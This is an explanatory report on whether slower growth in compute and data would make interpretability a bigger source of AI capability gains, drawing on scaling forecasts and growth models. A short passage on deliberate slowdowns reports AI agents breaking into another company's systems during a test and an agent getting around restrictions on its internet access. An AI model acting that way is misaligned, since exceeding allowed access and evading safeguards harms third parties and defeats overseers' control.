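# Would slower compute and data scaling make understanding AI models a bigger source of capability gains?

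## Interpretability, capability gains and the bitter lesson

Interpretability is the study of what a trained AI model has learned and how its internal parts produce its behaviour. To build a modern AI model, developers set up a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and an automatic training process tunes those numbers until the network's outputs fit a body of examples. The resulting model often works very well, but training doesn't reveal how it works. Interpretability researchers try to find out, mainly for safety, because someone who understands how a model works inside has a better chance of noticing that it will misbehave. That understanding may also help people build a stronger model, and how much it helps may depend on how fast computing power and training data keep growing.

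For example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, completes the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A network could produce that answer by rote, because Dallas and Austin often appear together in text, or it could first identify the state. The researchers traced the calculation and found an internal step that represents Texas. They could also alter that step, which makes it possible to test whether it causes the answer or merely accompanies it. In another test from the same work, described in *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, they replaced the internal values for "antonym" with those for "synonym". Given the prompt "the opposite of small is", the model then wrote "little".

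Findings like these have so far done little to change how companies make models. Developers still mostly train, evaluate and debug their systems with techniques that require no knowledge of how the systems work inside, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research that studies networks at the level of their components. Any capability gains from understanding models therefore have to be compared with the gains from everything else that improves them.

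### What goes into a stronger model

Developers can build stronger models by using more training compute, using more or better data, or finding better algorithms. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the training run, and "algorithms" loosely means the design of the network and how it is trained.

Researchers measure algorithms in units of compute because compute is easier to count. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI systems that help build their successors, defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. A training recipe that needs half the compute is therefore twice as efficient. In the paper's example, algorithmic progress had by 2026 cut the training time needed to match the text-prediction score of GPT-2, a 2019 language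 model, by a factor of 700. Effective compute is A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. A laboratory that doubles both has four times the effective compute, and on this simple picture it can expect the same model as if it had quadrupled its hardware and kept the old recipe.

Data fits awkwardly into this scheme. Cunningham and colleagues treat it as a separate input, but the usual measurements count its effect in A. A developer who removes junk from a training set will reach the same capability with less compute, and the statistics cannot distinguish that from a better network design. For this reason, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, prefers the term "software progress" and counts data selection (choosing, filtering or weighting the training data so that the model learns more from each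 piece) as part of it.

The simple picture also assumes that an improvement is worth the same factor at any size of training run, which is often false. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lets the factor vary with compute. If the old method reaches some level of performance with compute C, and the new method reaches it with C divided by f(C), then f(C) is the new method's compute-equivalent gain. The improvement is scale-invariant if f is the same at every C and scale-dependent if f grows with C. In the paper's small-scale experiments, switching between two standard procedures for adjusting a network's weights seemed to give a constant factor. But the gain from the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, grew with compute. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an older design, the LSTM, to reach an easy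 target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one that took longer runs.

How much a developer on a fixed budget can expect to gain from new ideas depends on whether progress is scale-invariant or scale-dependent. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), scale-invariant progress adds the same amount of capability at any budget, while the gain from scale-dependent progress can grow substantially with the budget. A single figure for effective compute hides this difference. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, still uses effective compute as a useful abstraction, partly because the big laboratories plan with it. It also warns that algorithmic progress may lower the cost of existing abilities faster than it produces new ones.

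Finding improvements takes compute as well. Developers use a lot of experimental compute, meaning compute for trial runs and tests that do not produce the released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that 9.6% of it went on the final training runs of released models. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, they estimated 22.6% and 12.3%. This is a sample of only three companies, and part of the remaining spending went on things other than experiments, such as generating synthetic data. Epoch AI reports, based on accounts from people who train frontier models, that many ideas look good in a small run but not in a large one. Experiments are therefore expensive, because a developer has to pay for larger runs to find out which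 ideas still work.

Much of that testing is black-box search, which means trying variants and keeping whatever scores best without explaining why it works. Cunningham and colleagues describe a nearly pure case, an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found savings cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while spending on human contributors kept producing improvements for longer. Black-box search uses experimental compute on every variant it tries. Someone who understands why a method works may be able to rule out bad variants without running them, which is a large part of understanding's appeal when trials are expensive. An insight still has to be tested before anyone relies on it in a large run.

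### Sutton's argument and its premise

The best-known case against relying on understanding is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, which describes a recurring pattern in seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps in the short term and which they find satisfying. Then progress levels off, and the breakthrough comes from general methods that can use any amount of computation. Sutton names two such methods, search and learning.

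His examples begin with chess, where the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding the special structure of the game. Search also succeeded in Go some twenty years later, in programs that learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, entrants who drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did far more calculation. Computer vision researchers replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes with networks that learn nearly everything from examples.

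People who cite the essay tend to apply it too broadly. Sutton criticizes building knowledge of a domain into a system, such as how good players think about chess or how people believe their own minds work. He does not discuss knowledge of why a trained network behaves as it does. He also grants that human knowledge always helps at first, and that using it and using more computation "need not run counter to each other". He objects that in practice they do, because time spent on one is time not spent on the other.

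Sutton's argument depends on the "continued exponentially falling cost per unit of computation", which he calls the ultimate reason for the bitter lesson. Researchers go wrong, he writes, by working as if the computation available to them were constant, in which case leveraging human knowledge would be "one of the only ways ...". He argues that over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available and methods that rely on human knowledge lose their value.

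Put that way, the lesson makes the better approach depend on how fast compute grows. Suppose a system full of built-in knowledge performs as well as a general method would with three times today's compute, then stops improving. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the general method would catch up in about nine months, before a typical project has recovered its costs. If compute grew 1.5-fold a year, catching up would take more than two and a half years, and if compute did not grow, the general method would never catch up.

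A slowdown in computing would therefore weaken or remove the premise. Sutton contrasts exponential growth with constant computation, and most realistic slowdowns fall between the two, so the lesson would weaken by degrees. The premise is also more vulnerable today than his wording suggests, because he writes of computation getting cheaper, while much of the recent growth has come from companies spending more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. Spending growth can end because companies run short of investment or electricity, even if chips keep improving. Sutton also doesn't address what happens to general methods when data runs short. A program that learns Go by playing itself generates its own data, whereas language models have depended heavily on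 text that people wrote.

### The spillover worry, and two ways to measure a contribution

Some people who care about AI safety worry about capability spillover, which is safety research helping developers build more capable models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* presents several possible routes for this as benefits. For example, understanding a model could show which parts of a computation it can skip, or which training examples would improve it in a desired way. Anyone can use a published finding, including developers who want only the extra capability.

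The usual reply, borrowed from Sutton's bitter lesson, is that interpretability leads to fiddly, specialised improvements that the next increase in compute and data will swamp. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) describes a version of this objection and rejects it, arguing that a finding about a network's insides can lead to a general method that scales well. Whoever is right, the reply relies on the same premise as the essay, since these improvements are much less likely to be swamped without a large increase in compute.

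Slower scaling could increase the share of a year's capability gains that comes from understanding models without increasing the absolute contribution of that understanding, meaning the size of the gain it supplies. The claim that scale swamps interpretability is about the share. People who fear that safety research is bringing dangerous systems closer should care more about the absolute contribution, because it changes when a given capability arrives.

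Understanding AI models can account for a larger share of capability gains even as its absolute contribution falls. When training runs stop growing, the yearly gains from bigger runs disappear, so understanding makes up more of what remains even if it delivers nothing extra. Its contribution may well shrink, because developers with less compute to spare run fewer experiments and so confirm fewer insights, and because scale-dependent improvements stop growing in value once the runs stop growing. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that much algorithmic progress is scale-dependent and needs ever more compute to deliver gains. If understanding's contribution fell by a third while total gains fell by half, its share would still rise.

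Improvements that work better at larger scale also make it hard to separate the contributions of understanding and compute. When an insight from several years ago helps more because this year's training run is larger, the added gain needed both the insight and the compute, and how to divide the credit is a matter of convention. An analyst who credits the whole gain to compute will see understanding's share jump when scaling stops, while one who credits it to the insight will see a smaller jump or none.

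A slowdown could also raise the absolute contribution of understanding to capability gains. Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers may have favoured methods that work well at large scale because they expected to keep scaling. Under a lasting limit on compute, they might look for ideas that get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Understanding would then contribute more only if it were better at finding such ideas than black-box search and data selection, which would compete for the same researchers and scarce experiments.

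## Forecasts of limits on compute and data

This report's question matters only if scaling slows down. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models, the strongest of their day, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Growth that fast can't last forever, but forecasters disagree about when it will end and whether power, chips, money or data will end it. The cause matters for interpretability because a shortage of chips would limit experiments as well as larger training runs, while a shortage of text would limit only the training runs.

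### Power and chips

In August 2024 Epoch AI published a study of how large a training run would be technically possible by 2030. The researchers considered four possible limits: electrical power, chip manufacturing, data, and the "latency wall", the time signals need to travel through a network of chips, which caps how many training steps fit into a few months. For power and chips, they used the expansion plans of utilities and chipmakers to estimate how much of the supply one developer could get, then converted the result into FLOP. They concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, which is 10,000 times the compute they attribute to GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023. Fourfold growth a year leads to about the same number, so in effect they forecast that scaling could stay on trend for the rest of the decade. They left open whether companies would pay for it.

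| Limit | Largest run it would allow by 2030 (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus (1 to 5 GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 500 to 15,000 |
| Power, many linked sites (2 to 45 GW) | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 150,000 to 5 million |

The forecast ranges are very wide. Even with many sites linked together, the low estimate for power is a tenth of what continuing the trend would require. The researchers expected power to run short first and chips second. Latency is far from being a problem.

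The power requirement can be estimated from Llama 3.1 405B, a large 2024 model that Meta trained on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling and surrounding equipment, that took 27 megawatts. A run on trend in 2030 would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by then, lower-precision arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long, which spreads the energy over more days. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, leaving about 200 times Llama's power, or roughly 6 gigawatts (GW). The nearly 300 data centres of Northern Virginia, the largest hub in the United States, had connections for about 5 GW in total. Epoch AI has since given a range of 4 to 16 GW for the largest runs of 2030. If runs stay as short as Llama's 72 days, the same calculation gives about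 17 GW, close to the top of that range.

Two years on, the study's power projections look cautious. The researchers thought campuses of 1 to 5 GW were likely by 2030. By spring 2026 the largest one Epoch AI knew of, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, already had about 1.1 GW. They also projected that AI data centres in the United States would use about 30 GW in 2030, up from about 3 GW across North America at the end of 2023. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, AI computing worldwide was drawing tens of gigawatts by July 2026. That figure doesn't settle the American projection, but it suggests that power hasn't held the industry back much so far. Expanding the grid is still slow, though. The study estimated that new transmission lines take about ten years and that new power plants wait an average of five years to connect to the American grid. Companies can avoid both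 delays for a while by building next to existing plants or generating their own electricity, but power could still become the limit once the good sites are gone.

The study correctly predicted what would limit AI chip production. An AI chip combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a factory joins them in a step called advanced packaging. The researchers calculated that the logic dies for the two million H100s expected in 2024 would use only about 5% of the relevant capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them, so they expected memory and packaging to limit production instead. In March 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that memory and packaging had limited production in 2025.

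Memory limits are hard to overcome because memory makers expand production slowly by the standards of AI. One analyst firm cited in the 2024 study expected production of high-bandwidth memory to grow 45% a year until 2028. Better chips close part of the gap between that rate and the growth of training compute. Developers can close more of it by using a larger share of the world's chips in a single training run, but only until they run out of chips to reassign.

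### How fast the supply of chips is growing

A forecast of continued scaling relies heavily on that reassignment. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, projected that training compute would keep growing four- to fivefold a year, so that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025. The same report has the world's installed capacity of AI chips growing only 2.3-fold a year. Training compute can grow faster than capacity for a while, because a single frontier run used only about 2.5% of it. But at those rates the share roughly doubles every year and would reach a quarter in 2028 or 2029. That is about as much as one company could probably devote to a run, since the 2024 study put the largest holding of any single developer at 10% to 40% of the total, and a developer also needs chips to serve its customers. After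 that point, training runs can't grow faster than the supply of chips for long.

Epoch AI has published two growth rates for the supply of AI computing power that seem to conflict. It reports that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. In October 2026, however, it reported that new capacity, the computing power added each quarter, had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

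The seven-month figure describes all the chips that exist, and the nine-month figure describes the chips that companies add. The two would match if sales always grew at the same rate, but they differ when sales growth changes. Suppose chipmakers sell 1 unit of computing power in the first year and 6 in the second, and after that sell 2.5 times as much each year, which gives 15 and then 37.5. The total goes from 1 to 7 to 22 to 59.5. It grows sevenfold, then 3.1-fold, then 2.7-fold, gradually approaching the 2.5-fold growth of sales.

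Something like this has happened. Additions grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 reached the market in volume, and about 2.5-fold a year afterwards. In another analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the world's total tripled in 2025 while new installations grew 2.7-fold. The choice of period also plays a part, perhaps the larger one. Emberson says in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that the researchers got the seven-month trend by fitting a line to quarterly sales since 2022. That trend therefore includes the 2023 boom, while the nine-month trend doesn't.

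Growth in the supply of chips has therefore slowed since 2023, and growth in the total will probably slow a little further even if sales keep their present pace. Epoch AI also found signs that sales growth is still falling, but these weren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull while buyers wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

If training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, Sutton's argument would be weaker but would still have some force. In the earlier example, the general method would take about 14 months, instead of nine, to catch up with the system that has built-in knowledge.

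Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, rising from the equivalent of 80,000 H100 chips to 760,000 by May 2026. Planned sites suggest slower growth after that. A site with 1.1 million is planned for July 2026, but Epoch AI lists no new record until October 2027, when a Google DeepMind site should reach 2 million. A site in Cedar Rapids should reach 3.5 million in November 2027, and Meta's Hyperion site 3.7 million in January 2028. If the seven-month trend continued, the record would be about 5 million by then. The apparent slowdown could be a gap in the list, since Epoch AI may not know of every site due to open in 2027. But companies also delay and cancel projects, which would make growth slower still.

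A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100 equivalents, according to the 2024 study. That is more than five times Hyperion's planned size. A developer could link several sites, as Google reportedly did to train Gemini Ultra, and the study's researchers didn't expect the connections between sites to be a serious obstacle. They noted that laying more fibre between data centres costs little compared with the chips.

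The largest training run that Epoch AI listed in spring 2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take 400 times as much compute, or a little over four years of fourfold annual growth. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so training compute is roughly on schedule to reach the forecast level by the end of 2029, with little margin. Laboratories disclose little about their training compute, and someone may well have trained a larger model since.

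### Money

Forecasts based on physical limits assume that investment continues. Epoch AI estimated in *AI in 2030* that the cluster for a leading model of that year would cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of present American GDP. Epoch thought the spending could be worthwhile. The revenues of the leading AI companies had been roughly tripling each year, and at that rate would pass hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. AI that raised productivity across the economy would be worth trillions.

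Spending has kept up with this so far. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute. Two more years of fourfold growth would take that to about $640 billion, and a third to about $2.5 trillion. Anthropic can't keep up that growth until 2030 unless AI becomes one of the largest businesses in the world within a few years.

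The companies that build the data centres are also reaching the limit of what they can pay for out of earnings. In June 2026 Epoch AI reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. They can do so for a long time if investors expect a return, but the pace of scaling would depend on investors' opinions, which can change quickly. *AI in 2030* lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a slowdown, along with tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy.

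If spending stopped growing, compute would still grow because chips improve. According to the 2024 study, the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, or grows about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, the general method in the example above would need more than three years to catch up. In such a severe slowdown, insights into how models work would stay useful for much longer before more compute made them less important.

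Some people expect cost to slow scaling before 2030. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, has estimated a slowdown around 2029. The philosopher Toby Ord expects it sooner, and predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+" in a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his writing on AI and compute. One of his concerns is the cost of scaling reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Much of the strength of recent reasoning models comes from reinforcement learning. When it was a small part of a developer's budget, the developer could scale it up enormously at little cost. Once it is a large part, each further increase costs about as much as an equal increase in any other kind of training.

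Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* points out that more compute for reinforcement learning produces better reasoning models, but this doesn't answer Ord's question of how much compute each improvement takes. If a given gain needs far more compute than it used to, scaling can keep improving models and still become a bad investment.

### What a slowdown would do to capabilities

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much slower compute growth would delay AI progress. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. An AI agent's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the agent completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months. OpenAI's total compute for research and development, including training runs and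 experiments, also grew at a steady exponential rate.

Their model has two parts. The time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, so Y = F(A × T), where A is algorithmic efficiency, T is training compute and F is some function. Algorithmic efficiency in turn improves at a rate that depends on experimental compute, E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. If E grows exponentially, then within months A settles into growing at λ/β times the rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that developers keep splitting their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions. The result is simple:

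growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

The constant γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute, which they estimate at about 0.45. In their formula, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

In the last equation, the 1 stands for larger training runs and λ/β for better algorithms. Their ratio doesn't depend on how fast compute grows, so under this model a slowdown leaves algorithms' share of progress unchanged and reduces their absolute contribution in proportion to compute growth. A slowdown therefore wouldn't make interpretability more important by either measure, unless interpretability helped researchers get more out of each experiment. The model can't capture that effect because it treats λ/β as fixed.

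This result depends on leaving out human researchers. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues let researchers contribute to new ideas alongside compute, with weights of about two-thirds for researchers and one-third for compute. Halving the growth of compute then slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%, which they consider a small difference.

The difference is larger for the share of progress that comes from algorithms. On their figures, if compute grows fourfold a year and research staff 1.6-fold, as at OpenAI, algorithms supply about 35% of the growth in effective compute. If compute growth falls to twofold a year while hiring continues, the algorithms' share rises to about 43%, but their absolute contribution falls by about 30%. These figures cover all algorithmic progress, only some of which comes from understanding how models work.

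Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by the technology news site *The Information*. In these projections, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. They assumed that it would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate after that. With the slowdown, AI agents would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. For one-month tasks at 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them would happen after 2028.

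The researchers acknowledge that the evidence for their model is limited. They tested it on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in training compute but share nearly the same training recipe. The researchers estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. When they plotted time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales, the points fell close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, as their model requires, but the line flattened somewhat at the top. A straight line fitted better once they corrected for differences in the ratio of training data to model size, which arose because Llama models of every size were trained on the same text. If the remaining flattening is real, further increases in compute lengthen time horizons less and the delays grow, so a one-week time horizon would arrive seven years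 late instead of two.

The most important assumption in Whitfill and colleagues' forecast is that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute alone. The METR researchers who introduced the time-horizon metric didn't share it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), they expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat", with more investment in algorithms making up part of the loss. They also thought AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, which would speed up progress again. Whitfill and colleagues assume this won't happen. They say their forecast holds only until a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software ever faster without needing more hardware, if that ever happens.

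Time horizons have grown faster since 2024 than the forecast's baseline of doubling every seven months. METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and Anthropic (2026), in *When AI builds itself*, put it at about four months. Yet OpenAI's compute grew at a steady rate through 2025, according to data that Whitfill and colleagues collected. If time horizons strictly followed compute, they shouldn't have sped up, so something else contributed, probably including the arrival of reasoning models. This is evidence against strict proportionality, but it doesn't show what would happen if compute growth slowed, because the leading laboratories' compute growth hasn't slowed yet.

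### Running out of text

Language models learn mostly from text that people have written, and the supply is finite. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI studied when developers would use it up. In 2024, Villalobos and others extended that work, estimating that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), excluding duplicates. The largest training sets they knew of had about 15 trillion, so there was room to grow about thirtyfold.

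Thirty times more data would support a training run with 900 times the compute, or up to about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, named after a 2022 DeepMind model, developers get the most from their compute by enlarging the model and its training set in the same proportion, so a training set thirty times larger goes with a model thirty times larger. If compute grows fourfold a year, developers would reach that point in about five years, around 2029. Web text alone wouldn't be enough for the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run that the study judged feasible. The study estimated that adding images, video and audio, and allowing for several passes over the same data, would raise the ceiling to between 6 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³² FLOP. The researchers thought that synthetic data, which AI models generate, might raise it further.

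The estimate of the stock is very uncertain. It could be as low as 100 trillion tokens, counting only collections that someone has already compiled, or as high as 3,000 trillion, counting private data. Epoch AI later found in *AI in 2030* that training sets were growing about 2.7-fold a year, and at that rate a thirtyfold reserve would last about three and a half years instead of five. Epoch AI still thought that developers could keep scaling until 2030, partly because reasoning training needs much less human-written data and in effect uses compute to generate its own.

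Limits on data seem to have slowed AI progress but not stopped it. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, reports that limits on the quantity and quality of data are already "somewhat reducing the gains to scaling pre-training", the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. The essay argues that progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more high-quality internet text, but that reinforcement learning and other new techniques kept up the overall pace. Developers have also begun paying for data they once got free. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to learn from, and companies such as Mechanize turn real software into practice tasks for AI models.

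Most of the Forethought essay concerns a later period, when AI systems do most of the work of improving AI software. The essay finds data shortages that would slow that process, but none that would stop it. One objection is that AI progress has depended on exponentially growing training data. The essay argues in response that better software gets the same capability from less data as well as less compute, and that researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment, so running more experiments takes more compute but not more data.

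Data quality is a harder problem. Developers have mostly improved their data by removing junk and copying what skilled people already know. Once AI systems are better than the best people, there's no one left to copy, and the systems have to produce data better than any that exists. The author expects this to be slower but still possible, since reinforcement learning already yields results beyond human level in some areas. AI systems also know today's methods from millions of human-written posts and programs, but nobody will have written about the new methods that AI systems invent. The author calls this a "paradigm tax", and would be surprised if all these problems together made the process take more than twice as long.

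The argument depends on each handicap being about the same size at every stage, so that each step takes longer than it otherwise would but progress can still accelerate. This assumption could easily be wrong. Data slightly beyond human level may be fairly easy to produce, because people can still check it, but data far beyond human level may be much harder, and each step would then take longer than the one before. The author is more worried about compute than about data. If many improvements need larger training runs to show their value, algorithmic progress might go half as fast with training compute held constant.

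So far, the shortage of good text has made data more expensive but has not ended scaling. Developers who are short of text but not of compute can run as many experiments as before, unlike those short of chips, and they have more reason to find out which examples a model learns the most from. Knowing what a model has learned could help with that, but so could selecting data by trial and error.

### Slowing down on purpose

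Developers can also slow down for reasons other than a shortage of compute or data, as some did in 2026. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Path to Astra* that it paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. This followed a July test in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

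Short pauses have a small effect on training compute compared with its growth trend. When training compute grows fivefold a year, a two-week delay corresponds to a difference of about 6% in the size of a run. Data centre construction also continues during a pause, so a developer can end the pause with more compute than it had before and make up much of the difference.

A lasting, coordinated slowdown would be different. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for one in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. The American government has not agreed. According to CBS News, President Trump said that month that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

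Under the slowdown Amodei wants, unlike in a chip shortage, developers would have plenty of compute that they weren't allowed to spend on larger training runs. They could use it to study existing models, and they would be under pressure to do so because the reason for slowing would be safety. That would favour interpretability more than a shortage would, at least if the rules didn't restrict research. OpenAI's September pause also covered evaluation and tool use, so it stopped a good deal of experimental work as well as training.

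### Limits before 2030

Money and chip supply look like the most likely limits before 2030, and both would be reached at about the same time. At Epoch AI's 2025 growth rates, a single training run would use a quarter of the world's AI chips by 2028 or 2029. If spending kept growing at its present pace, it would exceed any plausible budget soon after. OpenAI projects that its own compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. Epoch AI's researchers expected power to run short first, but so far it has given developers less trouble than memory and chip packaging. The supply of text is already a mild constraint, while latency should not be a limit before the 2030s.

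Epoch AI is the most confident that scaling will continue. In 2025 its researchers saw no single compelling reason for the trend to break before 2030, though they didn't rule out a break. But Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, also at Epoch, argued the same year in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that growth will slow as the wait for new capacity gets longer. Redwood Research's estimate of 2029 is close to OpenAI's projections. Ord's forecast is the earliest, with growth slowing from 2027, and good results from reinforcement learning over the next year or two would weaken it the most.

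Much of this disagreement is about revenue. If sales of AI services keep tripling every year, companies can pay for more memory plants, more power stations and a larger share of the world's chips, and the trend could hold until the end of the decade. If they don't, training compute will probably grow between 1.4-fold a year, the rate from better chips alone, and 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which new capacity has been growing. None of these forecasters expects compute to stop growing before 2030, so slower growth is the realistic case for interpretability researchers to consider.

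## Growth models of progress when compute stops growing

Compute growth will probably slow rather than stop, but assuming that it stops is the easiest way to see how much algorithms can achieve without more of it. Economists have built several growth models of AI progress, sets of equations that link inputs such as compute and researchers to capability. Models that give similar results while compute grows quickly give very different results once that growth slows or stops.

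### Better algorithms on a frozen training run

The standard model is C = A × T, where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Cunningham and colleagues explain that nobody can observe A directly. Researchers usually use scaling laws to work out how capability would depend on compute if algorithms never changed, then calculate A as C divided by T. Economists measure technological progress in much the same way, as the growth in output that more workers and machines can't account for.

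Suppose algorithms (A) and compute (T) are both 100, so capability (C) is 10,000. If T then stays fixed while researchers raise A to 1,000, capability rises tenfold, to 100,000. In this model, better algorithms can keep raising capability on the same hardware for as long as researchers keep finding them.

Cunningham and colleagues reject the standard model as a description of the past, because the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that algorithmic progress has mostly favoured large training runs. They offer an extreme alternative:

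C = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T, so better algorithms raise capability only while the developer has enough training compute to exploit them. With A and T both at 100, C is again 10,000. If A rises to 1,000 while T stays at 100, C is still 10,000, because the smaller number is still 100. Capability can't rise above T², however good the algorithms get.

The unused algorithms keep their value in this scale-biased model. If the developer later gets ten times as much training compute, C jumps from 10,000 to 1,000,000. In the standard model, the same extra compute would raise C tenfold, from 100,000 to 1,000,000. Capability ends up the same in both models, but the gains arrive at different times. Someone who measured A as C divided by T would record no algorithmic progress during the freeze and a tenfold improvement when the new compute arrived, although researchers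 had done all the work earlier.

A slowdown in compute growth produces a weaker version of the same effect. Suppose A and T again start at 100, with compute growing fourfold a year and algorithms threefold. After a year, A is 300, T is 400 and C is 120,000, a twelvefold gain. If compute then grows only 1.5-fold a year while algorithms still grow threefold, a year later A is 900, T is 600 and C is 360,000, a threefold gain. The following year, capability grows only 2.25-fold, because A now exceeds T and capability grows as T². The standard model would show 4.5-fold growth in both years after the slowdown.

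Real algorithms probably fall between the two equations. Gundlach and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimate that algorithmic progress in pre-training has been about 1.5-fold a year for small runs and 2.5-fold for runs at the frontier. A developer confined to small runs would therefore still have gained from new algorithms, but a bit less than half as fast, on a logarithmic scale, as one at the frontier.

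Insights from interpretability would face the same limit. An insight that removes waste from training runs of any size would help immediately, even if compute stopped growing, but one that helps only in very large runs would not be useful until there was enough hardware for those runs.

Progress can also stall because a training recipe has several parts. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes whose compute use adds up, so that 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, where A is overall efficiency and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. If A₁ and A₂ are both 200, A is 100. Even if one process no longer needed any compute, A would only double to 200, because the other process would use as much as before. Some processes also have a natural ceiling. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can only get twice as fast. An insight into one part of a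 model is likely to run into limits like these, unless researchers keep finding insights into the parts that use the most compute.

### Research that adapts to small runs

Cunningham and colleagues counter their own scale-biased model by suggesting that a lasting limit on compute might turn research towards methods that suit small runs. Economists call this directed technical change, where the direction of innovation depends on which inputs are scarce or plentiful.

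The reply is only a sketch, and Cunningham and colleagues list directed technical change among the subjects they have yet to model. One simple way to write it down is to add a kind of algorithmic efficiency, B, that helps at every scale:

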